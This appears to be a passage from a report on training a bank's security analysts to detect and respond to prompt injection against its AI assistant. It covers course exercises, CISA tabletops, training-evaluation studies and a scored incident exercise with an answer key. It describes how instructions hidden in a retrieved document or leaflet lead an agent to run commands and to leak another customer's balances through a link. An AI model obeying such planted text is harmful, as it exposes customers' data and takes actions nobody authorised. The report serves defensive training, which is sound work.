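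The university course in *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) is closer to the leaflet attack. Students receive an agent with tools for searching documents and running commands on a computer. They hide instructions in a document, and when the agent retrieves it, the instructions make the agent run a command. The bank could adapt this for SOC training by having one group carry out the attack and giving another group only the resulting logs.

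MITRE's scripts for simulating prompt injection can do the same on a copy of the bank's own assistant. This tests the equipment as well as the people, because if the analysts find nothing, the trainer can check whether they missed the records or the records never reached the SIEM. A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined incident, is better than a simulation for practising decisions that involve lawyers, managers or customers.

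In June 2024, CISA held a four-hour tabletop exercise with more than 50 AI experts from government and companies including Microsoft and OpenAI. They worked through an incident on an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information between organisations. A second exercise included critical infrastructure operators and tested a draft playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. These exercises could help a company learn whom to call during an incident, but they weren't designed to measure whether a tier 1 analyst can recognise an injection.

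### Evidence that training works

No published study appears to have tested how well SOC analysts defend AI systems before and after training. The nearest evidence comes from students investigating ordinary alerts.

In *EduSOC*, Higgins, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran a 90-minute simulated SOC with three university classes. Small teams sorted alerts about suspicious logins, malware, stolen data and similar problems. They could question five imaginary colleagues, such as a network specialist, played by a language model told not to give away the answer. Fifty students completed usable surveys before and after the exercise. The surveys had ten multiple-choice questions about SOC decisions and five items on the students' confidence in their own ability.

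Confidence rose, but gains in knowledge varied between the classes. The students answered the same ten questions both times, so some may have improved by thinking about them in between. There was no untrained group for comparison. If confidence rises more than knowledge, analysts might also be quicker to close alerts they have misunderstood.

*Toss If Perishable* (Hahn, Cherry and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 25 students who received 20 hours of training over five sessions. The trainers wanted to teach reasoning that remains useful when an analyst changes employer or tools. In the first of two scenarios, trainees had to ask a researcher for each set of records and explain why they wanted it. This is a good method because it shows the trainer how trainees are thinking before they reach an answer. The trainees enjoyed the sessions and thought the training would help their careers.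 But the study relied on observation, written reports and group discussion, without a test before and after, so it can't show how much anyone improved. The researchers had also picked the trainees from more than 60 applicants, preferring people with relevant courses or experience.

The earlier trial by Kersten and colleagues did measure working analysts' decisions, but only on network alerts.

Training companies and managers more often have attendance and satisfaction figures. If 40 analysts attend a course and 38 recommend it, the figures show that most liked it, but not whether their decisions improved. Even a simple test can mislead. Suppose an analyst sorts 20 traces, five of them attacks, before and after the course. Before, the analyst escalates two attacks and one harmless trace. Afterwards, the analyst escalates all five attacks and 12 of the 15 harmless traces. Recall has risen from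 40% to 100%, but mainly because the analyst now escalates nearly everything.

A fairer trial would train half the analysts, chosen at random, and delay training for the others. Both groups would sort new traces soon after the training and again three months later, and the trainer would count both missed attacks and wrongly escalated traces. A single SOC may have too few analysts to detect a small improvement, so ideally several would share the same test.

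### A 90-minute exercise on the bank's assistant

The bank could run a joint exercise with two tier 1 analysts, an investigator, a detection engineer, two data scientists, an incident commander and someone from the policy department. The exercise would draw on the leaflet case but use invented customers and a copy of the assistant. The facilitator would spend ten minutes explaining how the assistant works, then hand over records only when someone asks for them and gives a reason.

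| Minute | Event | Decision | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Four alerts arrive, one of them from an attack | Which should tier 1 escalate? | The look-up that the customer's question didn't need |
| 20 | A data scientist blames Friday's software update | Injection, drift or software fault? | Injection: the odd look-ups began on Thursday, and all followed the same leaflet passage |
| 35 | Another customer's balances appear in a link | Should the look-up tool stay on? | No; turn it off within five minutes |
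| 45 | The policy department offers to delete the leaflet | Accept? | Yes, but only after copying the retrieval store |
| 50 | A data scientist suggests restoring Wednesday's documents | What should the team roll back? | Only the leaflet, because a savings rate changed on Saturday |
| 60 | Forty conversations used the passage; nine led to look-ups, and six of those ended with the link | Whom should the bank contact? | The six customers now, while the investigator checks the other three look-ups |
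| 70 | The facilitator runs the detection engineer's new rule on 20 unseen traces | Should the rule go live? | Only if it meets the limits the team set in advance |

The detection engineer starts drafting the rule at minute 35, while the others handle the incident. By then, the analyst on duty should know that the bank's rules allow them to turn off the tool without asking. The last ten minutes are for discussion.

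Each decision is worth two points, for a maximum of 14. The team earns one point for choosing the best answer before the next event and one for naming a record that supports it. The second point limits the reward for guessing, since an analyst who escalates one of the four opening alerts at random has a 25% chance of picking the attack. A team fails the exercise, whatever its total, if it deletes the leaflet before copying it or leaves the look-up tool on until the end.

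A team can score well even when one member doesn't know what to do, so each tier 1 analyst should write down their first decision independently before anyone speaks. The facilitator should also record points separately for each role. If a team scores 12 out of 14 and loses both points on preserving evidence, the data scientists need more practice at that, even though the team may look well prepared overall.

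Three months later, the bank could repeat the exercise with the same opening alerts but with a software fault as the cause. Otherwise, people may learn that the answer is always an injection. If the policy department can't spare anyone, a language model could play that department's role, as in EduSOC, though the facilitator would have to check that the model doesn't reveal the answer.

### Training everyone or a few specialists

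Surveys suggest a general shortage of AI skills, but training a whole SOC takes much more money and time than training a few analysts. The SEC411 course costs $2,999 a person before taxes and takes about 24 hours. Sending all the analysts in a 24-person SOC would cost about $72,000 and take 576 working hours, while sending three would cost about $9,000 and take 72 hours.

Most of the 24 analysts would also have little chance to use what they learned. If the assistant produces ten alerts a week, each analyst handles one about every two and a half weeks. If one alert in 50 is a real attack, the average analyst sees one about every two years and four months. Three specialists who handled every escalated case would get far more practice.

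A first-line analyst who doesn't recognise a strange tool call may close the alert before a specialist sees it. The bank should therefore give every first-line analyst a couple of hours of training in reading traces and deciding when to escalate, with a short practice set every few months. Two or three investigators and detection engineers can take the longer courses and work with the data science team during the day.

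Deeper training for all analysts would be easier to justify at a company with dozens of agents connected to important systems, because the analysts would see such alerts every shift and be less likely to forget what they learned. Every data scientist on the on-call rota needs to know how to preserve evidence, however rare attacks are, because whoever answers the phone at night may be the only person able to copy the retrieval store before somebody changes it.
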